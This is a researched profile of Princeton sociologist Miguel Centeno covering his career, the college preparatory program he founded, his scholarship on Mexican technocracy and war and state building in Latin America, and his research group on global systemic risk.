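# Miguel A. Centeno: from Latin American states and war to global systemic risk

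## Who is Miguel Centeno, and what posts has he held?

Miguel Angel Centeno is a sociologist at Princeton University, where he has taught since 1990. He holds the Musgrave Professorship of Sociology and is executive vice dean of the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA). He became known for his books on Latin America, first on technocracy in Mexico (rule by officials who claim power on the basis of technical expertise) and then on war and state building across the region. Since 2013 he has also led a Princeton research group on global systemic risk, the danger that a local failure in the worldwide flows of information, money, goods, services and people will spread through the links between them and threaten the whole system.

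People interested in global risk read Centeno, a Latin Americanist, partly because he has published a good deal on the subject. He wrote the article "Global Systemic Risk" for the *Annual Review of Sociology* in 2015 with four co-authors, and he taught an online course of the same name in 2021. He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial intelligence and systemic risk, and edited *How Worlds Collapse* (2023) with three colleagues from the risk group.

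His older subject also bears on the newer one. Much of his work on Latin America is about state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example to collect taxes, keep order and administer its territory. When a shock spreads through a connected system, some government has to deal with it, and governments differ a lot in whether they can. The two subjects had more or less merged by 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when Centeno published one essay on whether democracies can handle systemic risks and another, with two co-authors, on Latin America's "COVID-19 nightmare".

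### Yale, market research and consulting

According to his CV, Centeno earned a bachelor's degree in history from Yale in 1980, with honors and on a scholarship, then did commercial work for several years before entering academic life. He started as a project director at Strategy Research Corporation in Miami, and his first listed publication is a report from that job on the Hispanic population of the United States. In 1981 he worked as an actor for a Los Angeles company called But Seriously Folks. A year later he was in New York with Arbitron, which measured radio and television audiences.

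Centeno returned to New Haven in 1983 and founded a business there called Latinfo. By 1984 he was a graduate student at Yale on a National Science Foundation fellowship. While studying, he kept consulting for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in Vienna and then for a New York firm. He earned an MBA from Yale's School of Organization and Management in 1987.

His doctorate was in sociology, and in its last years he spent much of his time in Mexico or among people who studied it. He consulted for a company in Mexico City in 1987 and 1988, taught at a university there, held a Fulbright-Hays fellowship, and spent 1989–90 at the Center for U.S.-Mexican Studies in San Diego. Yale awarded the PhD in 1990 and marked the thesis with distinction. (Anyone checking these details may run into a conflict: Kelly (2019), in *Miguel Centeno Named Vice Dean of Woodrow Wilson School*, gives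 all his Yale degrees as sociology. The CV is the better guide.)

### Professor at Princeton

Princeton hired Centeno as an assistant professor in 1990 and promoted him to associate professor in 1997 and full professor in 2001. Two books made his reputation, *Democracy within Reason* (1994), on Mexico's technocrats, and *Blood and Debt* (2002), on war and the Latin American state.

He also worked on subjects outside Latin America in those years. He spent 1992–93 in Moscow as a Fulbright lecturer at the Russian State Humanities University, just after the Soviet Union broke up. With Deborah Kaple he wrote "Salinastroika and Gorbymania", a comparison of the Mexican and Soviet reforms named after the two countries' leaders, Carlos Salinas and Mikhail Gorbachev. From 1999 he directed the International Networks Archive, a Princeton project that mapped globalization. In 2005 he also became a professor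 of international affairs at the policy school.

Centeno was named to the Musgrave Professorship in 2013. It is an endowed chair, which at Princeton is an honor for someone who is already a full professor, not a separate job. According to The Daily Princetonian's *New recipients of endowed professorships reflect on the importance of research* (2026), such a chair typically carries the name of a large donor, brings no raise, and stays with its holder until they leave, retire, die or move to another chair. Some departments add time off for research. A university spokesperson told the newspaper that holders stand out for administrative service as well as scholarship and teaching. Centeno had done plenty of all three by 2013.

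*Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named three of Centeno's books outstanding titles, in 1994, 2013 and 2016, and *Blood and Debt* received an honorable mention for the Mattei Dogan Prize in 2003. Princeton gave him its presidential teaching award in 1997. The Sociological Research Association, an honorary society, elected him a member in 2005.

### Wilson College and the Preparatory Program

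Since 1997 Centeno has rarely gone more than two years without running some part of Princeton. He first headed Wilson College, from 1997 to 2004. It is one of Princeton's residential colleges, where undergraduates live, eat and get much of their academic advice, and each is headed by a professor. Centeno had already spent four years as a resident faculty fellow at another, Mathey College. His CV lists the Wilson post under "First College" because Princeton removed Woodrow Wilson's name from the college in 2020.

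While he was head of the college, Centeno founded the Princeton University Preparatory Program with John Webb, who directed Princeton's Program in Teacher Preparation. Centeno seems to value it more than his other projects. The program works for three years with high-achieving students from low-income families at public high schools near the campus, to help them get into good colleges and graduate. Centeno dates its founding to 2000, while the university dates it to 2001.

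Princeton University traces the program to an internal review of how many of its applicants came from low-income families and from families where nobody had been to college, according to its slides for an event held by the Office for Students, England's university regulator. The founders partly modeled the program on Upward Bound, a federal program that began in 1965. Kelly writes that Centeno's own background as a low-income immigrant also led him to develop Princeton's program, and the university's *Princeton program is a model for helping low-income students attend college* (2018) describes it as his way of speaking up for students from families like his.

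At Trenton's main high school, about 16 kilometers from the campus, more than 60 percent of students qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches, the usual American measure of low family income. At Princeton High School, one kilometer away, the figure is 8 percent.

Students apply in ninth grade, at about 14 or 15. Staff consider grades, a writing sample, a teacher's recommendation, a video, the family's finances and a group interview, and they admit about 25 students a year. The whole program is free to families. Students spend six weeks on the Princeton campus in each of the next three summers, taking classes in writing, literature, mathematics, science and art. During the school year they attend weekly after-school workshops and monthly Saturday ones. They also tour colleges, go to the theater and practice for admission tests, and in the final year the weekly sessions turn to college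 applications and financial aid. Staff stay in touch after students leave for college and can offer help in an emergency.

The first class to finish the program went on to 16 colleges, and two of its members went to Princeton, the university reported at the time. By the program's tenth year, nearly 70 percent of alumni had completed college within six years, according to Princeton University's *PUPP alumni demonstrate program's success through 10 years* (2010).

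The program's leaders later commissioned an evaluation from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a non-profit testing organization. *Positioning for College Success* (Millett and Kevelson 2018) presents the evaluation, and ETS called the program's record "unassailable". According to Princeton's summary of the results, more than 90 percent of students stayed for all three years. Nearly all alumni enrolled in college, almost two-thirds of them at highly competitive colleges, and a third went on to graduate or professional degrees. The graduation rate was close to 70 percent.

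The outcomes are clearly good, but it is harder to tell how much the program caused them. In slides from a few years after the evaluation, Princeton compares a 75 percent degree rate for the program's alumni with 11 percent for "low-income peers". That gap very likely overstates the program's effect, because the program chooses teenagers who already have strong grades and a teacher willing to vouch for them, and most of them finish in the top 15 percent of their high school class. Such students would graduate from college more often than low-income students in general even without help. A fairer comparison would be with applicants whom the program turned down. ETS gathered its data and opinions from students, alumni, families, school counselors and college admission staff, among others.

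There is better evidence that the program changes which colleges its students attend. *College Access Program Alumni Reflect on Their Experiences in the Program* (Millett, Saunders and Kevelson, 2018) reports on an ETS survey of alumni that received 126 replies. Some respondents believed that they would not have gone to college without the program, and others that they would have gone to a less selective one. They could only guess, but a counselor at Ewing High School who had seen students from the program go on to Duke and the University of Pennsylvania also thought nobody at home would have steered them there. The choice of college matters because selective colleges tend to have more money for financial aid and support, and ETS cites research in which low-income students graduate from them more often.

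Washington University in St. Louis has modeled its own program on this one. The program was still running in August 2026. Princeton University's *Princeton summer programs help high school, community college, veteran, transfer and other students* (2026) reports 70 students at that year's summer institute. O'Neill, writing in the *Princeton Alumni Weekly* on the tenth anniversary, quotes Centeno as saying, "It is the best thing I have ever done professionally."

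### PIIRS, the sociology department and SPIA

From 2003 to 2007, Centeno was the founding director of the Princeton Institute for International and Regional Studies (PIIRS), which supports research on world affairs and on particular regions. One project from those years was a conference on why countries repeatedly fall into debt. He edited the resulting book with Harold James and John Londregan, and PIIRS published it in 2005. The institute later funded the risk research group that he founded in 2013, according to the Social Science Research Council's profile *Miguel Centeno*.

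He spent the following academic year at the University of Salamanca in Spain, and in 2009–10 was acting director of Princeton's Latin American studies program. He chaired the sociology department from 2012 to 2017. The risk group began in his second year as chair.

Dean Cecilia Rouse appointed Centeno vice dean of Princeton's policy school for three years from July 1, 2019, and put him in charge of its undergraduate and graduate programs. Princeton founded the school in 1930 and for decades called it the Woodrow Wilson School, but removed Wilson's name in 2020. The school teaches undergraduates, offers master's degrees in public affairs and in public policy, and trains PhD students. In 2021 Centeno and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* for more diversity in the teaching of international affairs, which fits well with the Preparatory Program.

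He has since become executive vice dean. According to Princeton's advertisement for a *Senior Associate Dean, Academic Administration*, the person in that post reports to the executive vice dean and manages about 19 people, who handle the curriculum, graduate admissions, student advising and career services. The undergraduate program alone offers about 60 courses and seminars a year. The executive vice dean also decides which faculty members teach what each year, with the senior associate dean's help.

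Two undated pages from the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, the profile *Miguel A. Centeno* and the staff *Directory*, list him as executive vice dean, Musgrave Professor of Sociology, and professor of sociology and international affairs. His CV, which runs to about 2023, lists him as vice dean and gives no end date for his directorship of the risk group. It also lists two books then under contract. One is on global systemic risk, with his co-editors on *How Worlds Collapse*. The other, *The Consolation of Discipline*, with Gavin Cook, grew out of a long-running interest in the sociology of discipline.

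## What did he argue about war and the state in Latin America?

Centeno's two best-known books are about what Latin American governments could and could not get done. *Democracy within Reason* describes how a small group of experts ran Mexico's government and remade its economy around 1990. *Blood and Debt* covers the nineteenth century, when governments across the region fought repeated wars but still did not learn to tax. The governments in both books fail in much the same way, by being unable or unwilling to make rich people contribute.

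### Mexico's technocrats

Carlos Salinas was president of Mexico from 1988 to 1994. His party, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), had governed since 1929, but he and his closest colleagues had risen through the federal bureaucracy rather than elections. Salinas had a doctorate from Harvard, and his finance minister, Pedro Aspe, one from MIT. To study this group, Centeno did fieldwork in Mexico and surveyed department heads in the executive branch, the pool from which the next national leaders would come.

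In *Democracy Within Reason* (1994, second edition 1997), Centeno attributes the technocrats' takeover to three developments. Power became concentrated in the bureaucracy, a new generation of technocrats used political networks to rise within it, and the people at the top shared a belief in free markets and in leaving policy to experts. The title refers to the limited role this belief left for voters.

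He had published a general theory of technocracy a year earlier in "The New Leviathan" (1993), which appeared in Spanish as *Redefiniendo la tecnocracia* (1997). He defined a technocratic regime by the interaction of a certain kind of official, certain institutions and a certain ideology, so putting experts in high office is not enough to create one. He named five things that help such regimes arise: the complexity of governing, a claim to rule based on results, the autonomy of state institutions, a stable regime, and the country's place in the world system. He was pessimistic about whether technocracy and democracy could coexist.

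The results in Mexico looked good for a while. To attract foreign capital, Salinas's team balanced the budget, tied the peso to the dollar and opened the country to trade, above all through the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Capital flowed in, but 72 percent of foreign investment in 1992 went into the stock and money markets, which investors can leave in a day. The fixed peso also became too expensive, which encouraged imports and hurt exports. In January 1994 the Zapatista guerrillas rose in the southern state of Chiapas, and in March a gunman killed the PRI's presidential candidate. The peso collapsed in December, weeks after Salinas left office, and lost half its value.

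Centeno (1997), in *La revolución salinista*, admits that he had not seen this coming. While finishing the book in 1993, he considered ending it, purely for effect, with a question about a young Zapata waiting in the jungles of Chiapas, but decided that was too sensational. In hindsight, he puts much of the blame on the technocrats' isolation. Because nobody outside the group could stop them, they could push through their early reforms, but their mistakes also went uncorrected. Aspe's fixation on inflation became national policy unchecked, when a more public debate might have forced an earlier and gentler devaluation. The technocrats also acted politically, withholding economic figures and, Centeno thinks, keeping the peso high partly to win middle-class votes in the August 1994 election.

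Centeno also argued that expert rule could not deal with inequality. About half of Mexicans were poor before Salinas took office. Salinas's antipoverty program cost less than 1 percent of national income, and the money went largely to places where the government feared opposition. Centeno compared the program to a loan that eases a cash shortage but cannot cure a bankruptcy.

It is less clear that Salinas had a better option. In *After the Fall*, a review of ten books on the period, Centeno (1997) criticizes writers who attribute too much to the president's personality. He concedes that if Mexico depended on foreign money as heavily as several of them claimed, Salinas may have chosen the best course available. The alternative he names is making the Mexican upper class invest its money at home, but he doubts that any government could have done so without far more drastic political change.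 The technocrats' policies also outlasted their reputations, and by 1997 even the main left-wing party accepted NAFTA.

### Tilly's thesis and the Latin American record

*Blood and Debt* tests a theory drawn from European history, which the sociologist Charles Tilly summed up in 1975 as "war made the state, and the state made war". By the sixteenth century a European ruler needed a professional army, which cost so much that he had to tax the whole country and employ officials to assess property, collect the money and keep accounts. The officials stayed when peace came, so the ruler entered his next war with a stronger state. The political scientist Samuel Finer called this the extraction-coercion cycle. Rulers who could not keep up tended to lose their territory to those who could.

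In the article *Blood and Debt*, which shares its main title with his later book, Centeno (1997) measures state capacity by taxation. He points to two signs of the cycle in British and American budgets. Revenue rose in wartime and did not fall to its old level afterwards. Both governments also came to rely less on customs duties, which a few soldiers in a port can collect, and more on domestic taxes, which require a working administration.

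He then looked for the same signs in 11 countries between 1810 and the 1880s: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela. He counted civil and international wars, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths. Because the records are patchy, he compared budgets directly instead of using formal statistics.

For most of the nineteenth century, at least a third of these countries were at war. In the 1840s, the army and the debt together took more than 90 percent of Argentina's budget and about 80 percent of Brazil's. But taxes did not rise to match this spending. Brazil and Chile have the most reliable figures, and neither ever raised half as much revenue per person as Britain.

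Centeno writes that customs duties supplied at least two-thirds of revenue in both Brazil and Chile, against roughly a third in Britain. This holds up well for Brazil but not for Chile, where his own table shows customs at 18 to 60 percent of ordinary income from 1846 to 1868. His main point doesn't depend on the two-thirds figure, because domestic taxes were tiny in Chile too. The most important, an old church tithe, brought in less than 3 percent of revenue by the 1860s.

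### Brazil's war with Paraguay

Brazil shows how a government could fight a long, expensive war without building a tax system. From 1864 to 1870 it fought Paraguay alongside Argentina and Uruguay in the War of the Triple Alliance. The army and the debt took 73 percent of the Brazilian budget in 1864, 84 percent in 1865 and 87 percent in 1867. The war thus created an urgent need for money, the first link in Tilly's chain.

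The government met much of that need by printing money. The currency in circulation rose from 29 million milreis in 1864 to 151 million in 1870. The government also borrowed, including £5 million in 1865, and its net debt rose from £4.5 million in 1863 to £9.3 million in 1871.

Customs duties remained the main source of ordinary income during the war, although by Tilly's account they should have shrunk as a share of income while domestic taxes grew. They supplied 78 percent of ordinary income in 1864 and 74 percent in 1868. Taxes on wealth and production stayed below 4 percent even in the war years. Parliament created a tax on buildings but left out the most valuable rural properties, and nobody enforced a new tax on industry and the professions.

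European governments also borrowed for their wars, and many of them later raised taxes to pay the debt. Centeno writes that this never happened in Latin America.

### Why the chain broke

Part of the explanation is that governments had easier ways to get money. They could get loans from London in the 1820s and again from the 1860s. In between, Peru could sell guano, the bird droppings that European farmers bought as fertilizer. Customs and royalties rose from 35 percent of Peru's ordinary income in 1846 to 95 percent in 1857, and between those years the government abolished an old direct tax that fell mainly on the poor. Centeno compares this with the Spanish Habsburgs, who had American silver and willing bankers and so never had to take fiscal control of their provinces. The English crown had to tax because it had much less outside money.

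Even governments that wanted to tax often had nobody to collect the money. The wars of independence had wrecked the colonial order and left the region full of armed men who answered to local strongmen. Brazil gave up on a census in the early 1850s because people of almost every class suspected it would be used to tax or draft them. Ecuador could not get its officials to use double-entry bookkeeping. During the war with Paraguay, Argentina's government faced 85 rebellions and 27 mutinies at home. Centeno thinks war can strengthen a state that already has some authority and a working bureaucracy but cannot create either, and that most of these wars came too soon after independence.

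The rich also refused to pay, and he gives this the most weight. In 1880, with the Chilean army marching on Lima, Peru's finance minister proposed a small tax on capital to pay the troops, but the proposal failed. The government then asked the public for a loan of 10 million soles and got 1 million, mostly from ordinary people. The Peruvian elite held back because a change of government or even of flag did not usually threaten a landowner's property, whereas a peasant revolt might. The English gentry and Dutch merchants had accepted high taxes because they feared what a Spanish or Catholic victory would do to them. Latin American elites rarely feared a foreign enemy that much, and they were too divided for any one group to make the others pay.

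Paraguay is the exception. Its first dictator, José Francia, controlled nearly all the land and foreign trade, and the country had no foreign debt when the war of 1864 began. It paid for the war by mobilizing its own population, but lost so badly that its state practically ceased to exist. Centeno takes the case as support for his argument about sequence, since the strong state existed before the war. He also allows that Paraguay may be the one country in the region where outside threats built a state in the European way.

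### From the article to the book

Besides taxes, Centeno's 2002 book examines whether war had created national identity and citizenship, using conscription records and the names of streets and monuments. He found that it mostly had not, and that wars destroyed institutions and hardened the divisions within each country.

The book also addresses why international wars were so rare, a question the article left aside. Kacowicz (2004), in a review titled *Blood and Debt*, identifies the book's three puzzles as the weak state, the scarcity of international wars and the relation between the two. Centeno, in *The Peaceful Century*, describes the relation as circular: governments with little authority could not organize large wars, and without large wars they had less reason to build authority. The wars that did happen were mostly limited. Stuenkel (2016), in *Blood and Debt*, notes a further difference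 from Europe, where Poland and Saxony disappeared as states. Weak states could survive in Latin America, where no country was wiped off the map and borders today are close to those of the mid-nineteenth century.

This is not entirely consistent with the article, in which Centeno found no difference between civil and international wars in their effect on taxes. That finding makes it harder to blame the shortage of international wars. He also argued that a state's weakness could cause a war. Bolivia could not tax its highland elite, so it looked to the nitrate deposits on its coast for revenue, which brought it into conflict with Chile in 1879. Both can probably be true, with weak governments fighting over easy money but unable to sustain the kind of total war that remade Europe.

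### The critics

Many later scholars accept Centeno's negative finding. Schenoni (2019) describes a consensus, which he says includes Hillel Soifer and Marcus Kurtz, that war did not make states in Latin America. They disagree with Centeno mostly about what he left unexplained, such as why Chile ended up with a much more capable state than Peru if war did so little. Kurtz, in a 2013 book, looks to society at the time of state building, especially whether landowners depended on forced labor and whether elites could cooperate. Soifer (2015) stresses whether leaders wanted a strong central state, which was likelier in a country with one dominant city, and whether they sent out their own officials or left the work to local notables. Centeno's article had already credited Chile's success to an unusually united elite, but he calls the reasons for that unity a matter of debate and suggests "just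 sheer luck" as one of them.

Cameron Thies challenged Centeno more directly in 2005. He argued that researchers should study lasting rivalries between neighboring states as well as wars, because a government that expects a fight has reason to raise taxes even if the fight never comes. He found that such rivalries increased taxation in twentieth-century Latin America. His finding is compatible with Centeno's evidence, which ends in the 1880s, and Paraguay under Francia looks like an early example. But it weakens any general claim that outside threats had no effect on the region's states.

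Scholars also dispute how governments paid for war. *How War Made the State*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, statistically analyzes Latin America from independence to 1913. In that analysis, conflict between states either had no effect on tariff revenue and loans or was associated with lower levels of them. Conflict was also associated with a falling currency, which acts as a tax on everyone who holds money. Coups and civil wars were about twice as likely during international wars.

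This is a plausible correction to the view that customs and foreign loans paid for the wars, since an enemy navy can close a port. Centeno reports that blockades of Argentina in 1827, 1839 and 1846 caused fiscal crises. He had also described the printing of money at length, and suggested that it might have left the state with some lasting capacity, because a government has to control the currency before it can tax through inflation. Still, printing money takes far fewer officials than collecting an income tax. The finding changes the account of how governments paid for war, but it doesn't show that war gave them a tax administration.

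Schenoni's own argument is the hardest to reconcile with Centeno's. He thinks the effect of a war on the state depends on who wins. Governments on both sides build up armies and revenue to fight, but the winner keeps what it has built, while defeat discredits the losing government's institutions and lets its opponents dismantle them. Two countries that look alike during a war can then diverge for decades.

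Centeno's article contains a good deal of evidence for this. He writes that defeat practically eliminated the state in Mexico in the 1850s, Paraguay after 1870 and Peru in the 1880s, and that government grew in victorious Argentina and Brazil. Chile beat Peru and Bolivia and took the nitrate fields, and by 1900 nitrate and iodine supplied half of its government's revenue. There is also some contrary evidence. After losing to Chile, Bolivia's elite became more willing to pay for a state that could protect them, and some of Mexico's moneylenders came to support stronger government after the defeat of 1848.

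Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a strong state. By Centeno's test, a government that lives on nitrate revenue hasn't become stronger in the way that matters, because it still cannot tax its own citizens. If the test is whether it can run an army, keep order and build railways, victory clearly helped Chile. Centeno's evidence convincingly shows that nineteenth-century wars did not produce broad domestic taxation. But it reveals much less about the decades after each war, and it can't support the stronger claim that winning or losing made no lasting difference.

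### Later books on states and war

An updated Spanish edition of *Blood and Debt* came out in Colombia in 2013, before Soifer and Schenoni published the work described here. By then Centeno had moved on to a wider history of the state with Agustín Ferraro, which they published in three volumes on Spain and Latin America. *Republics of the Possible* (2013) covers liberalism and the nation state, *The Rise and Fall of the Developmental State* (2018) covers governments that tried to direct economic growth, and *The Neoliberal State* (2023) covers the market reforms that followed. In the last volume, Centeno returned to the period of Salinas. He lists another manuscript with Ferraro, *Without State or Nation*, as under review.

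*War and Society* (2016), written with Elaine Enriquez, moves from Latin America to a general sociology of war. It starts from the paradox that war kills people and ruins communities but has also created some of the closest human bonds and many lasting institutions.

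## How did he come to study global systemic risk, and what does he mean by it?

While Centeno was writing *Blood and Debt*, he was also collecting data on which countries trade with, travel to and telephone each other. By 2013 he was running a research group on how failures spread through such links. He argues that the world economy has become more efficient partly by doing without slack, so a local failure can now cause serious damage far away.

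### From maps of globalization to risk

From 1999, Centeno directed the International Networks Archive, a website where researchers could find data on flows between countries. Two years later he and the sociologist Eszter Hargittai edited a journal issue called "Mapping Globalization". In their introduction, *Defining a Global Geography*, they asked how fast the world was integrating and who was at the center of the "global web". They put world exports at $7 trillion a year, or 21 percent of world output, and currency trading at $1.5 trillion a day. The Mapping Globalization Project later became a partnership between Princeton and the University of Washington.

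Around 2003 Centeno wanted to extend the data back thousands of years and publish an atlas of about 200 maps. In *PIIRS Project on Historical Globalization*, he complained that theories of globalization went far beyond the evidence. He offered seven conjectures, none of them about a failure spreading through a network. Two of them were that integration comes in cycles and that earlier empires, such as Rome and Britain, had been hubs of similar networks.

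In 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–08, Centeno and Joseph Cohen published *Global Capitalism*, a sociological account of the world economy. In September 2012 he organized a two-day conference at Princeton on "emergent risk". Five months later he and four colleagues asked PIIRS, the institute he had once directed, to fund a research community.

In that proposal, *Global Systemic Risk*, Centeno, Cinlar and colleagues (2013) trace the idea for the community to the success of the conference. They call the financial crisis a stark example of systemic risk and quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had told a Princeton audience in 2010 that research on decisions with unknowable odds could help explain crises. They don't mention the archive or *Global Capitalism*, so it is an inference that those projects led to the risk work. The inference is fairly safe, because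 Centeno was already treating globalization as a network, and the archive's first data covered roughly the period since the 1970s, when he thinks the risk began to grow.

But he did change his emphasis. Around 2003 he wrote that the globe had been this connected before, but by 2015 he was calling its connectedness unprecedented. In *Global Systemic Risk* (2022), his slides for a colloquium in Poland, he takes a middle position, saying that the connections are not new but their speed, scale and tightness are.

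### The research community

The other four founders were Erhan Çinlar, a probability theorist in operations research; Avinash Dixit, an economist; Adam Elga, a philosopher; and Stanley Katz, a historian of law and philanthropy at the policy school. When Princeton University announced the group in *PIIRS interdisciplinary research community to explore global systemic risk* (2013), it had 21 core faculty members from more than a dozen disciplines, including computer science, engineering, finance, history and psychology. The members included Simon Levin, an ecologist interested in what ecosystems and banking systems have in common, and Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist. PIIRS promised the group up to $750,000 over three years.

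Gary Gorton, a Yale finance professor, gave the first public lecture, on the financial crisis, in October 2013. Two months later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on the risks of superintelligent AI. Princeton's page for the community also lists a symposium on managing systemic risk and a conference on global agriculture, both held jointly with Columbia in 2014, and later talks on nuclear safety, drug development and the siege of Leningrad. Undergraduate fellows wrote theses on risk. More than 8,600 people have enrolled in Centeno's Coursera course, *Global Systemic Risk*.

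The community also paid for research. According to *A Risky Proposition*, a 2014 Princeton University feature, Elga was running experiments on how people judge a small but real chance of catastrophic failure. He expected many of them to misjudge it, and thought policymakers might likewise grow complacent because the worst had not happened yet.

### What the terms mean

In April 2010, ash from a volcano in Iceland disrupted flights across Europe for about a week. Workers on Kenyan flower farms lost their jobs because the flowers could not reach Europe, and Nissan stopped making some models in Japan for lack of parts. Centeno calls connections like these tightly coupled, meaning they have so little slack that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. He defines the global system as the set of tightly coupled interactions that keep information, money, goods, services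 and people moving.

He also describes it as a complex adaptive system. Millions of people and firms make their own decisions, respond to each other, and together produce a pattern that nobody designed. Airlines, for example, keep adjusting the world's flight network to demand, fuel prices and weather, but no central office draws it up. Effects can be far out of proportion to causes. In an example from the proposal, a blown tire in Detroit leads to canceled flights in Tokyo.

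The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure to be expected in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Such accidents are normal in the sense that they result from the system's design. Better operators and parts can make them rarer, but in a large enough system several small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw.

The proposal separates systemic risk, which spreads by contagion, from emergent risk, which threatens the parts of a system because they take part in it. The financial crisis involved both. Losses on American mortgages spread from one institution to another, which is systemic risk. Banks and funds also faced emergent risk just by being in the market. They had become so entangled that none of them could judge how risky many of its own trades were, and the crisis ruined some that had been relatively healthy and careful.

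The founders don't keep the two terms apart for long. They define emergent risk as a threat to the parts, but later in the same discussion they worry about emergent risk to the whole system. By 2022 Centeno had a stricter test for systemic collapse. The system must lose its core function, the damage must be hard to undo, and the main cause must lie inside the system, even if an outside shock set off the collapse. By this test the ash cloud caused only a disruption, because planes were soon flying again.

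### Two weeks of food

Centeno uses Puerto Rico as a simple example of the trade-off between efficiency and resilience. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *We're in This Together* (2016), he says that the island usually has only about two weeks' worth of food. Importing much of its food is cheaper than growing it, but the island could run short if bad weather closes a port.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the island imports everything it eats and has 14 days of food when a storm closes all its ports. A 10-day closure would leave four days of food, but a 21-day closure would leave people with nothing to eat for the last seven days. If the storm also cuts the power and a quarter of the stock spoils, the food lasts only ten and a half days. The power failure makes the port closure worse, which is why Centeno says that these systems cannot be studied in isolation.

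Slack would help. With 28 days of stock, the island could get through the 21-day closure with a week to spare. It could do the same with its original 14 days of stock if local farms supplied half its food and survived the storm, because the stock would then last 28 days. But somebody has to pay for the extra warehouses and the more expensive local crops every year, including the many years without a long closure. A shop that skips the expense can charge less, so competition tends to reduce the slack over time.

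### The five cases

*The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (2015), which Centeno wrote with Manish Nag, Thayer Patterson, Andrew Shaver and Jason Windawi, is the main academic statement of the theory. (His CV lists it as "Global Systemic Risk".) Centeno and his coauthors look for empirical support in case studies of trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health. The proposal and Centeno's talks and interviews show what he thinks can go wrong in each.

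In trade, manufacturers keep small inventories and buy from fewer, larger suppliers. Much of the world's freight passes through six narrow passages: Panama, Suez, Gibraltar, the Bosporus, Hormuz and Malacca. Centeno and his co-founders add that shortages could arise even if all six stayed open, because suppliers depend on other suppliers.

The financial crisis showed that a system can fail even when its parts look sound. Vu Chau, an economics student with a fellowship from the community, explained that before the crisis regulators had focused on individual banks, assuming that safe banks would make a safe system.

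Of all infrastructure, Centeno worries most about the internet. He considers it fairly robust by design, but power grids, banks and transport all rely on it, so a failure large enough to stop it would stop them too. He doubts that people could simply return to the technology of 1975, since they would have to rebuild ships and planes to work without the internet.

Climate change does not fit neatly into the theory. In 2013 the founders listed it among possible topics as "Address global warming (?)". The community also said that it would concentrate on human-made organizations and on short- to medium-term risks, which does not describe global warming well. Climate fits the theory better as a source of shocks to food, trade and power networks than as another such network, and in 2022 Centeno listed it as something that will bring more instability.

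In public health, he pointed out during the Ebola epidemic that crowded cities give a virus more people to infect and that air travel carries it abroad. He warned in 2014 that the conditions already existed for a pandemic that would spread too fast for the authorities to contain, and Covid-19 proved him largely right six years later.

These examples make the mechanism believable, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is. Researchers who look for failures that spread will find some, and failures that stopped at the first link rarely make the news.

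### Why complexity outruns analysis

Centeno and his co-founders write that the global system has so many interactions that a conventional analysis of it is arguably impossible. If each part of a system either works or fails, a system with *n* parts has 2^*n* possible states. A system with ten parts has 1,024 states, and one with 20 has more than a million. In his 2022 slides, Centeno uses the example of 100 actors, which can form about 1.3 × 10^30 different groups. A computer checking a million of these every second would need about 40 million billion years.

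The number of links between pairs of parts grows far more slowly, from 45 with ten parts to 190 with 20 and 4,950 with 100. Researchers can therefore list the links in a fairly large system, but they cannot feasibly test every combination of failures.

But the number of states is a poor guide to the danger, because most of them almost never occur. Suppose 20 parts each fail 1 percent of the time, independently of each other. No more than two are down at once 99.9 percent of the time, and an engineer could check all 211 of the states, out of about a million, in which that is true. The calculation doesn't hold when tight coupling makes failures depend on each other, as when one power cut stops the pumps, the phones and the trains together. Bad combinations are then likely, as well as hard to find because the system is complex.

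### Has the risk grown exponentially?

When Princeton announced the community in 2013, Centeno said that the risks from global interdependence had "grown exponentially since the 1970s". Taken literally, this means they grew by a roughly steady percentage each year. To show that, he would need a measure of risk covering those decades, and he doesn't offer one. In the proposal, he and his colleagues say that systemic risk has increased exponentially, but they also ask how anyone could measure it and whether it rises in proportion to complexity or faster.

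Their evidence is the accelerating growth of international transactions since the late 1970s, but this measures activity, and more activity does not necessarily mean more risk. In the *Alumni Weekly* interview, Centeno makes the more defensible claim that interdependence has grown exponentially.

Finance has better measures of systemic risk than most fields, and they don't show a steady rise. The Nobel-winning economist Robert Engle built a measure of the risk of a new financial crisis. According to Gold (2019), that risk was "pretty low but rising rapidly" a decade after the last crisis. Das, Kalimipalli and Nayak (2022) use a network model to study how globalization affects systemic risk in emerging markets, and connect that risk to credit cycles. Financial risk seems to rise and fall with borrowing, even if the financial network keeps growing.

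Links can also absorb shocks. If a storm destroys Puerto Rico's crops but spares its ports, imports will feed the island, while a self-sufficient island would go hungry. Whether a link helps or hurts can depend on the size of the shock. Suppose a bank defaults on $10 million, and any lender can survive a loss of up to $2 million. If the bank owes everything to one lender, that lender fails too. If it owes equal amounts to ten lenders, each loses $1 million and they all survive. But if the default is $50 million, each of the ten loses $5 million and they all fail, whereas with a single lender, only that one would have failed.

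More links can make ordinary years calmer and the worst year worse. This fits Centeno's warning that complex systems may look stable while they become more fragile, but it also means that we cannot tell from the number of connections alone whether the world has become more dangerous overall. *The Double-Edged Sword of Global Integration* (Grant and Yung, 2017) examines both robustness and contagion among international firms. Centeno's CV also lists a 2021 paper, with several colleagues, on how a community-supported fishery became more resilient during the pandemic by rewiring its network.

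It seems clear that more people now depend on distant suppliers and shared networks, so a large failure can reach more of them. It is still an open question whether such failures have also become more likely, and the answer probably differs between food, finance and disease.

### How later researchers have used the idea

Other researchers share Centeno's view that these risks need separate treatment. Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *Things are different today*, argue that societies have managed conventional risks fairly well but systemic ones less successfully. Wernli, in *Understanding and governing global systemic crises in the 21st century*, uses ideas from complexity research to analyze the 2008 crisis and Covid-19.

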